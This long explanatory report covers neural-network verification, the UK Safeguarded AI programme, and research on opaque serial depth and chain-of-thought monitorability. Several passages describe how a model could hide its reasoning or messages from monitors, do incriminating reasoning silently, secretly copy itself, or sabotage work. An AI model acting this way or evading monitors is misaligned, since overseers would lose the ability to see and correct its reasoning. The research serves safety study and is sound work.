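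| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label of one picture survives changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. Most of the image tasks concern only small changes to one picture, so a proof for that picture doesn't apply to others. The ACAS Xu proofs involve a far smaller network, but each covers a whole region of possible encounters because the network has only five inputs.

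Vision transformers are the closest of these to language models, most of which also use the transformer architecture. To make verification feasible, the networks were cut down to two or three layers and a standard component was replaced. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of test pictures correctly.

Developers can also train a network so that it is easier to verify, though this can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a network trained this way that sorts small photographs into ten categories and is right 83.5% of the time. A verifier could prove that 66.0% of the test pictures would still get the right label if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. Training for changes four times as large lowered accuracy to 57.2% and the proven share to 35.5%. A wider version of the first network was right 85.4% of the time, but its proven share was only 60.3%,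 and the verifier failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 14% of the pictures. On a harder set of pictures, however, widening a network raised both accuracy and the proven share slightly.

Users must also trust the verifier, and verifiers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one of the winner's answers and 94 of the fourth-placed tool's as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks with no recorded error, although an AI model wrote most of its code in two months. Many verifiers also don't account for rounding in computer arithmetic. The organisers want every verifier to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users would have to trust only the checker.

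### How far this is from a language model

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There are too many possible sequences to try them all, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may, in the worst case, have no alternative. To do better, the verifier needs a set of inputs with structure it can use, such as all the strings that fit a fixed pattern.

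Current attempts use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million weights. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied a verifier to one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model. They built each layer's set of inputs from variants of a sentence that they had run through the model, so the results do not combine into a proof about the whole model.

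Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of a model as large as the 355-million-weight version of GPT-2. They allow small changes to the list of numbers that represents each token. By their own calibration, these changes are typically 3–7% as large as those from swapping a token for its nearest neighbour, and no other sentence that a person could type falls within the allowed range. Part of their error bound comes from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, so the result falls short of a full proof. They certified 41% of cases, while a search for violations found none in 91%, and each case took about 45 minutes.

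The invoice assistant would run on a model far larger than either, and the company wants to know how it would respond to every email a thief might write. Nobody is close to verifying a model of that size for all such emails.

A more modest plan is to verify a small filter and put it in front of the large model. The competition includes two sentence filters meant for this, one that recognises users asking whether they are talking to a machine and another that deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers boxes in the space of those numbers. Nobody has verified that model, so there is no proof that a new paraphrase of a covered sentence will be mapped into the same box.

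*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a guaranteed limit on the probability of an unsafe output, because earlier methods for rare outputs give only estimates. Such a limit may be the strongest guarantee possible for a model that picks its words partly at random.

### Shorter proofs and the need for understanding

People can sometimes use verifiers to prove things about a network without interpreting it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated what happens when the proof also has to be short. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a list, and wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all possible lists.

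The simplest proof runs the network on every list. With 64 possible numbers and four numbers per list, this takes about 16.8 million runs. The result is exact, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. Someone who understands the network can write a proof that takes less computation. These transformers solve the task roughly by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof can check both facts directly from the weights, for instance by comparing how strongly the network attends to each of the 64 × 64 pairs of numbers. It must then bound the effect of everything in the weights that doesn't fit this description.

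Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies along these lines and measured the length of each proof and the tightness of its bound. Shorter proofs seemed to require, and to provide, more understanding of the mechanism. Bounds were tighter when that understanding was more faithful to the network. The main obstacle was small leftover errors in the weights, which had no pattern that a proof could use. A short proof has to use the worst case for each error, and the worst cases add up from step to step, much as in the two-unit example.

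In the follow-up paper *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine permutations of five objects. They turned their explanation of these networks into a proof, which guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The proof ran only three times as fast as trying every input. Proofs built the same way from explanations in earlier research gave no useful bound on accuracy.

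These results suggest that proving things about large networks will require understanding how they work. Trying every input is impossible for a language model, so a proof needs a shortcut, and in these experiments the shortcut came from understanding the network. But both tasks are tiny, and neither paper proves that short proofs must depend on understanding. Developers might train networks to be easier to prove things about, as they do with small image classifiers, or an AI system might find a short proof that a checker accepts but no person can follow. Nobody has shown either method working on a language model.

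Verification can also test an existing interpretation of a network. Earlier work had given two attention heads, which are small components of GPT-2, the same role of detecting repeated words, and the two looked alike when people inspected one input at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. They proved that very small changes to the input numbers could not shift one head's main focus in any of the 60 sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

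Ladner and Althoff studied the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate a layer of a model using features people can interpret. They retrained one to make it easier to verify, which cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%. But they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of its 20 most active features when synonyms replaced words in a sentence. They attributed this partly to GPT-2, whose predicted next token changes after 21% of single-word substitutions. If proofs about large models need interpretations, the interpretations will have to be much more stable than this.

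### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a network's output does not cover the effects of that output. Whether two aircraft collide, for example, also depends on the wind, the sensors and how the other pilot reacts. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending proofs to these effects in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), using three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

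For the invoice assistant, the world model would describe how suppliers bill, how the bank processes orders and what thieves can do. The specification might limit the chance of paying a fraudulent bill to one in a million per year. The verifier would have to prove that the assistant stays within that limit in the world the model describes. Such a proof is far more ambitious than a guard that checks account numbers, and it could in principle cover the judgment claim.

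The most common criticism is that the world model may be wrong. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that its conclusion holds in the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world. For the threats that worry people most, nobody has a detailed enough model or could measure the starting conditions it would need. A thief can deceive the assistant using a method the model omits, and the proof will still be valid.

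Supporters answer that a model can be useful without predicting everything, if it allows for a wide range of possible events and the guarantee holds for all of them. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded, takes this approach. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann wants models that can represent uncertainty even where nobody can assign probabilities, and monitors that compare what happens in use with what the model allows. If the two diverge, a simpler backup controller can take over, an arrangement that engineers already use in aviation. These measures work well when the world departs from the model in a way that a sensor can detect in time. They do little about a cause of harm that the model's builders never thought of and the monitor doesn't measure. A model that allows for a very wide range of events may also leave a verifier unable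 to certify any system that does useful work.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make explicit how guarantees for AI agents depend on conditions. They propose separate checks on whether a plan fits the user's instructions, whether the agent is approved to act in its surroundings, and whether each movement is physically safe. Each check has a probability of success. If each succeeds at least 99% of the time, the chance that all three succeed is at least 1 − 3 × 0.01, or 97%, however their failures are related. But once the agent leaves the approved conditions, the later guarantees no longer apply. Bensalem and colleagues also say that estimating these probabilities from an agent's runs is an unsolved problem, because the runs are not independent trials.

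### What counts as harm

Even with a perfect world model, somebody would have to define harm precisely enough for a proof. Ammann's example is a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. But suppose the invoice assistant ignores the electricity bill and the power company cuts off the supply. By this standard the assistant did no harm, because the supply would also have been cut off if it had done nothing, even though the business bought it to pay bills.

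A second difficulty, which philosophers call preemption, arises when one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. Suppose the assistant pays a fraudster all the money in the account, and another thief would otherwise have taken it the next morning. The company ends up no worse off than if the assistant had done nothing, yet most people would say that the payment harmed it. For such cases, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) ask in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* whether the action actually caused the outcome and whether the outcome was worse than a chosen default. If the default is "bills paid on time", the unpaid electricity bill counts as harm. But somebody has to choose the default and decide how bad each outcome is.

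People may also disagree about both. Paying every supplier after 60 days helps the company's cash flow but may ruin a small supplier. Ammann treats such disagreement as an open research problem and hopes to draw on methods for combining the preferences of different groups. These methods can make a choice fairer or more legitimate, but a proof would take that choice as given.

Everyday instructions are no easier to formalise. In an example from Bensalem and colleagues, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents' hydration and wellbeing, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The deadline and room numbers are easy to formalise, but wellbeing isn't, and the instruction doesn't cover a resident who seems ill during a rest period. Bensalem and colleagues describe automatically translating informal wishes and policies into checkable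 rules as a problem that is still unsolved.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a specification only has to rule out the outcomes that matter most in one setting, not capture everything people value. This can be quite feasible. Engineers who run a power grid, for example, already have limits on voltage and on the load of each line that they can write down exactly. The reply works less well for a general assistant. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought nobody could list all the safe actions, and listing everything that could go wrong is about as hard. Prohibitions also don't make a system useful, since a system that does nothing satisfies most of them.

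### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* set aside £18 million of this for a single new organisation to do the machine learning research for AI systems that manage things such as infrastructure with quantitative guarantees. ARIA also hoped to show governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

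In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, he has since become a technical adviser and Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

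The £18 million went to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. Dalrymple's leading example of what the tools might produce was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in May 2026 it still had money to allocate for applications. Ammann also thinks countries are less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time.

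The change brings the programme closer to what people can already prove. A firewall is ordinary software with a fairly clear specification, and nobody has to understand a neural network to verify it. An AI model may write both the code and the proof, because a small trusted checker will reject a proof with a mistake in it. The company that installs the firewall therefore has to trust the checker but not the model, and somebody still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the right firewall. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and the programme spends part of its money on tools to help people examine them.

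## Proofs about how much reasoning a network can do unseen

A limit that follows from a network's architecture still holds after retraining, unlike a verifier's proof about one set of weights. The best-developed limit of this kind concerns the transformer, which can do only a limited number of computation steps in a row before it has to produce output.

Language models now do much of their reasoning in writing. Before answering a hard question, a model typically writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. If a harmful plan took more steps than the model could do without writing, it would have to work out part of the plan in text that people can read. This is one of the few arguments from design that bear on the goal claim, which is that the invoice assistant has no aim of its own.

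### How information moves through a transformer

At each layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token in the text. To compute a token's hidden state at layer 5, it uses the layer-4 states of that token and the tokens before it. If the tokens run from left to right and the layers from bottom to top, information can move up and to the right, but never down. A forward pass is one trip from bottom to top, at the end of which the network picks the next token. That token then enters at the bottom as new input.

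In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues based a safety argument on this layout. If a 26-layer model has computed a result by layer 20, later tokens can use it only from layer 21 up, which leaves at most six layers to build on it. To make the result available from layer 1, the model has to write it out as a token. Any long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which acts as the model's working memory.

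Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, distinguish this necessity from a mere propensity to think out loud. A model may write out reasoning that it could have done silently, and a person who reads the text may catch misbehaviour. Further training can change that habit, but the necessity remains as long as the architecture does. Their "externalized reasoning property" is that for hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. The first part follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human text and so tend to use words as people do.

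The number of steps a person would take is a poor guide to whether a task is too hard for a network to do unseen. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, but a network can do it in three by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two. Counting the network's layers isn't enough either, because engineers disagree about what a layer is, and some layers do much more than others.

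### Circuit depth and opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the argument exact using circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. A circuit is a set of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never form a loop. In their version, a gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of two, or apply a function such as ReLU to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, so a million additions done side by side have a depth of 1.

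The same function can have many circuits, so its circuit depth is the depth of the shallowest one:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* that compute *f* of (longest path in *C*).

Only circuits of reasonable size count, meaning that the number of gates is at most a polynomial in the number of weights. Without this condition, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would make deep functions look shallow.

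Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a state that people can read. To calculate it, someone first marks the readable points in the computation, such as the input tokens and every token the model writes. Each readable point is a function of the readable points before it, and that function has a circuit depth. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

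Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's code describes one. The algorithm starts at each readable point and works backwards. At every operation it adds that operation's depth to the greatest depth among its inputs, stopping when it reaches another readable point. An operation that combines *n* numbers, such as a sum, has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up, because gates combine numbers in pairs.

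Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, so the depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them (2), which makes 3.

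The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The weights can take any value without changing it.

They also worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest, with about a billion weights, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers all the earlier text. Each has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens, or 181 at the maximum of 32,768. Reading the input and choosing the output add 48, so the bound is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to this total. The largest model has 27 billion weights, about 27 times as many, but its bound is 11,662, only 2.6 times as high.

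Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that does the same calculation in seconds from a network's code. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those they found by hand, because it misses some ways of rearranging the sums. It needs only the architecture, so developers can run it before training. The researchers tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights, and got a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model with a similar number of weights in use. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But the comparison is loose, because their model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and a text of 128,000.

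### Architectures with more room for unseen reasoning

Developers can remove this limit by changing the architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived how the bound grows for several designs. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the size of the hidden state, *T* the number of tokens and *K* the number of reasoning steps. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | Longest path without readable text | Growth of the bound |
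|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers once | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the whole text | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought | Up through the layers again at every reasoning step | *L* × *K* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Persistent opaque memory | Through every earlier use of the memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

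A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next within the same layer, so the path can be as long as the text. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as input instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps in the smallest Gemma model would raise the bound from 4,490 to about 4.5 million if nobody can read the hidden states.

The memory case depends on how the system stores its notes. If the invoice assistant keeps its notes in English, each note is a readable point and the bound does not change. If it stores hidden states, it can resume Monday's unfinished calculation on Tuesday and store the result for Wednesday, so the unread path grows for as long as the company uses the assistant.

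Some text generators draft a whole passage at once and revise it over several rounds. If only text passes between rounds, the opaque serial depth is that of a single round, about the same as for an ordinary transformer. A person who reads the drafts may still learn less than from a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a draft with the answer 8 followed by one with the answer 7, where the reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

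### The ceiling of a task

A depth of 4,490 is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks a network could do within it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tasks and examines how well any transformer could do them without the content of its chain of thought.

In these proofs, a circuit is shallow if its depth stays the same however long the input is. The gates can read any number of inputs at once and count them, so a long sum takes one step, and a forward pass is shallow whatever the length of the text. Running the network ten times is also shallow, because ten fixed-depth circuits in a row still have a fixed depth. The proofs don't cover a chain of thought that gets longer with the question, because the number of passes grows.

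The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For questions *x* of length *n* with correct answers *y*(*x*),

ceiling = max over circuits *C* of Pr[*C*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)],

where *C* ranges over circuits up to some fixed depth, with a number of gates up to some fixed power of *n*. A transformer's own depth and size determine which limits apply to it.

The main test is like following a row of five cups as somebody rearranges them. The input is a list of rearrangements, and the answer is their combined effect. The test uses the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so a guess is right one time in 60. Anyone who writes down the order of the cups after every move will get the answer. The order of the moves matters, and a shallow circuit can do no better than guessing once the list is long enough, so its accuracy ceiling is essentially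 1/60. For a similar task that tracks the turns of a dial with 60 positions, the ceiling is 1, because the order of the turns doesn't matter and a shallow circuit can add them up.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about the accuracy of a transformer that writes a chain of thought. The theorems hold for every transformer, regardless of training.

**Necessity.** Suppose somebody replaces the finished chain with text that does not depend on it, such as a row of dots or the question repeated. Then

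accuracy after replacement ≤ ceiling.

The proof is that the answer now comes from a shallow replacement followed by one forward pass, and the two together form a shallow circuit.

**Depth.** Suppose a shallow procedure tries to imitate the model's chains. Let *η* be the average distance between its chains and the real ones, where 0 means that they have the same distribution and 1 that they never overlap. Then

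accuracy with the chain − ceiling ≤ *η*.

If a model is right 90% of the time on the cup task, *η* must be at least 0.88. For a model to do well on such a task, the tokens in its chain must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the size of the question.

**Locality.** After the chain ends, the model produces its answer in one forward pass. Therefore

accuracy with the chain ≤ best accuracy of a shallow circuit that reads the question and the chain.

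Once the chain is finished, all the long sequential work is done, and a shallow circuit can pick out the answer.

The theorems need no unproved assumption, but the value 1/60 depends on a standard conjecture that circuits of constant depth, even with gates that count, cannot do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can. Most specialists believe this conjecture.

### Experiments with the chain removed

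He and colleagues trained small transformers on the cup task with lists of up to 128 moves. Networks that wrote down the running result after every move were right every time, at every length. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Networks trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers also needed the written steps. On lists of 32 moves, they scored between 71% and 80% with the steps and about 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

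Other networks learned to answer with no chain, and deeper ones could track more moves. With two layers, they could track about the first 8 moves, with four about 30, and with eight about 110. A network can track far more than one move per layer because it can combine many pairs of moves at once. These figures directly measure how much step-by-step reasoning a network can do unseen, though only for one artificial task.

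Some of the results follow from the theory less directly than He and colleagues suggest. They trained four-layer networks to write down only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on, and all of these networks scored no better than guessing. The theorems don't imply this failure, because a chain with half as many entries as the list still grows with the list, and combining two moves in one pass is easy. The networks evidently failed to learn something their architecture allowed.

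A similar problem affects the tests on larger models. He and colleagues described the cup task in words to four open Qwen3 models with between 4 and 32 billion weights. On lists of four moves, the largest was right 62% of the time with its chain and about 1% of the time when filler replaced it. But its accuracy also fell from 60% to 1% on the dial task, which has a ceiling of 1. They report that they had expected little or no drop there. These models had learned to work through such problems in writing and could not do otherwise when asked, even when the task didn't require written steps. Four moves are also well within what the two-layer networks managed in one pass. The results show that these models depended on their chains, but the ceiling cannot explain that dependence on the dial task and is unlikely to explain it on lists this short.

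Nobody knows how much reasoning a model can do on mathematics problems without writing it out. He and colleagues let four open reasoning models write a full chain of thought, then replaced it with filler and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On a set from AIME, a harder American school competition, one model's accuracy fell by 82 points. The largest model kept the most accuracy without its chain, but the share of problems that required the chain was roughly the same at every model size.

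Cutting the chain short also lowered accuracy. With only the first half of its chain, one model solved 33% of the AIME problems, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of them. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain did, although the answer still appeared in at least a third of the shuffled chains.

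If shuffling the tokens in a model's reasoning chain lowers its accuracy, that may show only how the model reads the chain, not that its reasoning lies in the order of the words. He and colleagues demonstrate this with two hand-programmed networks that write identical chains. One answers with the most frequent token, so it is still always right after the shuffle, while the other guesses unless the chain is in the expected order. A drop in accuracy after the whole chain is replaced does show that the particular model depended on the chain's content.

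### Depth is not skill

The Gemma figures are upper bounds, and they depend on which operations count as one step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, got 1,954 for the same small model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had put at 4,490. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do the work of several, and they run more of the operations in parallel. Depths are therefore comparable only when people calculate them by the same rules. For a standard transformer, their version is roughly

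*L* × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. For the small Gemma model this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to their detailed count.

A network may also use very little of its depth. *Think Fast* (2026) measured what leading models could do without a chain of thought. They had reached a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. That task length was doubling about every 373 days, although the uncertainty was large (167 to 691 days). Adding filler tokens made almost no difference for most models and tests. That fits the theory, since filler gives a transformer more room to work in parallel but no more steps in a row.

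Depth has grown much more slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models increases with roughly the fourth root of the number of weights in use. They estimate that it will double every three to four years if developers keep multiplying training computation by five each year. The comparison is rough, because *Think Fast* tested leading models and the depth trend comes from open ones. But it suggests that networks are learning to do more within a nearly fixed number of steps, which a company would miss if it tracked only depth.

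The ceiling theorems' limit of 1/60 applies only to lists that are long enough. The required length depends on the network, and no theorem gives it for a real model. Opaque serial depth can be given as a number for a real model, but that number doesn't identify which tasks can be done within that depth. So the company cannot tell from either result whether its assistant could plan a fraud in one forward pass.

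There are reasons to expect serious planning to take many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, low-depth circuits cannot solve every case of a standard mathematical form of planning under uncertainty. Korbak and colleagues think that sabotage, or a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would probably require extended reasoning. They leave open whether all of the worst harms require it, and they expect models to be able to do more tasks with only unseen reasoning as they improve. Harm in ordinary work may require very little reasoning. If the invoice assistant already favours a supplier, it can approve that supplier's inflated bill without planning.

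### A necessary chain need not be honest

By the three theorems, a network cannot do a long sequential task without carrying the intermediate results somewhere in the chain, but the chain need not be truthful or even readable. A network could track the cups in a private code, with each word standing for a different arrangement than it appears to, and all three theorems would still hold. They also hold, with small changes, for chains made of hidden states.

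The chain also doesn't have to contain everything that influenced the answer. Korbak and colleagues note that even on a hard task, a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part silently. Suppose the invoice assistant compares 40 bills in writing, then selects the wrong one for payment because of reasoning it did in a single pass. A reader would find 40 accurate comparisons but not the reason for the choice.

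According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a transformer can in principle hide messages undetectably in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that someone who deliberately trained a model to do this would eventually succeed. In the tests they cite, models that needed their chain of thought to do a task struggled to evade a monitor while still doing the task well. Those results are evidence about the models tested, and new training could make models better at evasion.

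### Deciding which states are readable

Calculating opaque serial depth requires a list of readable points, which the architecture does not supply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a state belongs on the list, though they admit that the decision involves judgment. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at the state. The other is to consider what training optimised the state for. If training mostly rewarded text that imitates human writing, or that people liked, the words probably mean what they appear to mean. Reinforcement learning on hard problems weakens this inference, because it also rewards whatever is useful to the model. They think current chains of thought are probably still readable, but that much more of this training could change that.

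Sheffield and colleagues, who did the work at the safety organisation Redwood Research, replace most of that judgment with a rule. They count a state as "natural-language-rooted" if it meets these conditions:

- The model began, from its initial training, by producing media that people can understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has since expanded what it can output there, for example by adding hidden states or new tokens without a human meaning.
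- Nobody has modified the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data, for example by training its sentences to encode hidden states.

They add that training must not treat the tokens as part of one continuous calculation and send correction signals back through them to adjust the weights. Such signals could push the tokens towards meanings that no person would recognise.

The depth between natural-language-rooted states is a version of opaque serial depth. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training plan and how the developer will use the model can calculate it before training begins. It covers the whole AI system, including several copies of a model that send each other messages, but excludes outside tools. If an assistant writes a program and has a computer run a billion steps of it, those steps don't count, because somebody could read the program.

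Under this rule, a standard transformer's depth stays low however long its chain of thought is. A chain of thought that is latent or made of invented tokens multiplies the depth by the number of steps. Looped transformers, which run through their layers several times before each token, multiply it by the number of loops. Some networks that look recurrent are only moderately deeper than a transformer, because the definition uses the shallowest equivalent circuit. Mamba, for example, normally passes a hidden state along the text, but an equivalent calculation handles the tokens in parallel.

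The two groups disagree about blended tokens, where the model passes on a weighted mixture of likely words at each step instead of a single word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the mixture as readable because it is still made of words and the training has not changed, while Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque because the model never received such mixtures in its initial training. A chain of 1,000 steps is therefore 1,000 times deeper by the second standard than by the first. The groups agree about generators that pass only text between drafts. A system such as DiffusionGemma, which also passes hidden numbers, gets a high depth under the Redwood rule.

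Sheffield and colleagues designed the rule so that ordinary training after the initial stage would not change its result. Reinforcement learning, imitation of another model's outputs and penalties for long chains all leave the depth unchanged, even if the chain turns into gibberish. A test of legibility could be run only once the model existed, and it might tempt developers to train the chain to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report depth as a supplement to direct tests of whether people can follow the chain.

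The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a network can do unseen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeats a small normalising calculation many times in every layer. These repetitions add 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200 to its depth, although each one handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest making exceptions or weighting paths by how much computation they involve. They consider errors of this size tolerable because the changes that worry them most would multiply depth by hundreds or thousands. The measure also doesn't reflect later training, which is harder to correct from a design document. A transformer that reasons in plain English can have the same depth as one whose chain of thought has turned into private shorthand, and only tests on the trained models can distinguish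 them.

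## Architecture claims tested on two released models

In 2026, researchers could compare depth with measured behaviour on two released models. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, passes hidden numbers from one round of drafting to the next, which by a strict count makes it far deeper than an ordinary transformer. Yet it was not much harder to monitor than its conventional counterpart. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, reportedly runs some of its layers more than once for each token, but OpenAI's chief scientist put its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Despite this similar depth, Astra differed from OpenAI's earlier models in how easy it was to monitor. Neither case is a clean test of whether depth predicts how easy a model is to monitor.

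### How DiffusionGemma refines a block of text

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, from left to right. DiffusionGemma works on a block of 256 tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block over several rounds. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe the procedure:

1. The model reads the prompt once and stores the result.
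2. It fills the canvas with random tokens.
3. It runs the canvas through its layers. Each position can draw on every other position, including later ones. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
4. It picks a token for each position according to these probabilities. It keeps the tokens it is most certain of and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
5. For each position, it also computes a list of numbers that blends all the candidate tokens.
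6. It feeds the tokens and the lists back in and returns to step 3.

If *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at some position, and *e*(*v*) is the list of numbers that the model uses to represent *v*, then the blended list for that position is

*s* = Σ *p*(*v*) *e*(*v*), summed over the whole vocabulary.

For example, if the model gives "bank" a probability of 60% and "shop" 40%, the list is 0.6 times the numbers for "bank" plus 0.4 times the numbers for "shop". The model stops when its predictions are confident and no longer changing, usually after 12 to 16 rounds, with a maximum of 48. For a longer answer, it adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

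Someone who reads only the finished text can't see these lists. The model could compare several options for a word without the text showing it, or select an early word because of a later one.

### Two depths for one model

Google made DiffusionGemma by adapting Gemma 4 26B, a conventional model. DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends on whether the blended lists count as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated it both ways for texts of 256,000 tokens, using the kind of automatic count introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

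| Model | Blended lists | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B | None | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma | Counted as readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma | Counted as opaque, 48 rounds | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is therefore either 28.6 or 1.1 times as deep as Gemma 4 26B. The higher figure assumes the maximum number of rounds. If every round adds the same amount, the two totals imply a depth of about 12,400 per round and 11,100 for reading the prompt. A typical run of 16 rounds would then have a depth of about 210,000, ten times that of Gemma 4 26B.

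Small differences in the table mean little. The 31B model is larger than the 26B model but its bound is lower, partly because the 26B model is a mixture of experts. The 26B model's code sorts the tokens to send them to the right experts, then undoes the sorting. The program counts these steps even though they involve no reasoning.

### Squeezing the hidden state through a few tokens

To decide between the two figures, Engels and colleagues tested how much information the model needs from the blended lists. After each round, they kept the most probable tokens at every position and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. This erased any information the model might have stored in the less likely tokens. They tested the altered model on problems in programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

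The altered model did as well as the original with only the eight most probable tokens at each position. It also did as well with only the tokens that had a probability of at least 3%, of which there can be at most 33. So the model did not need the remaining tokens for these problems.

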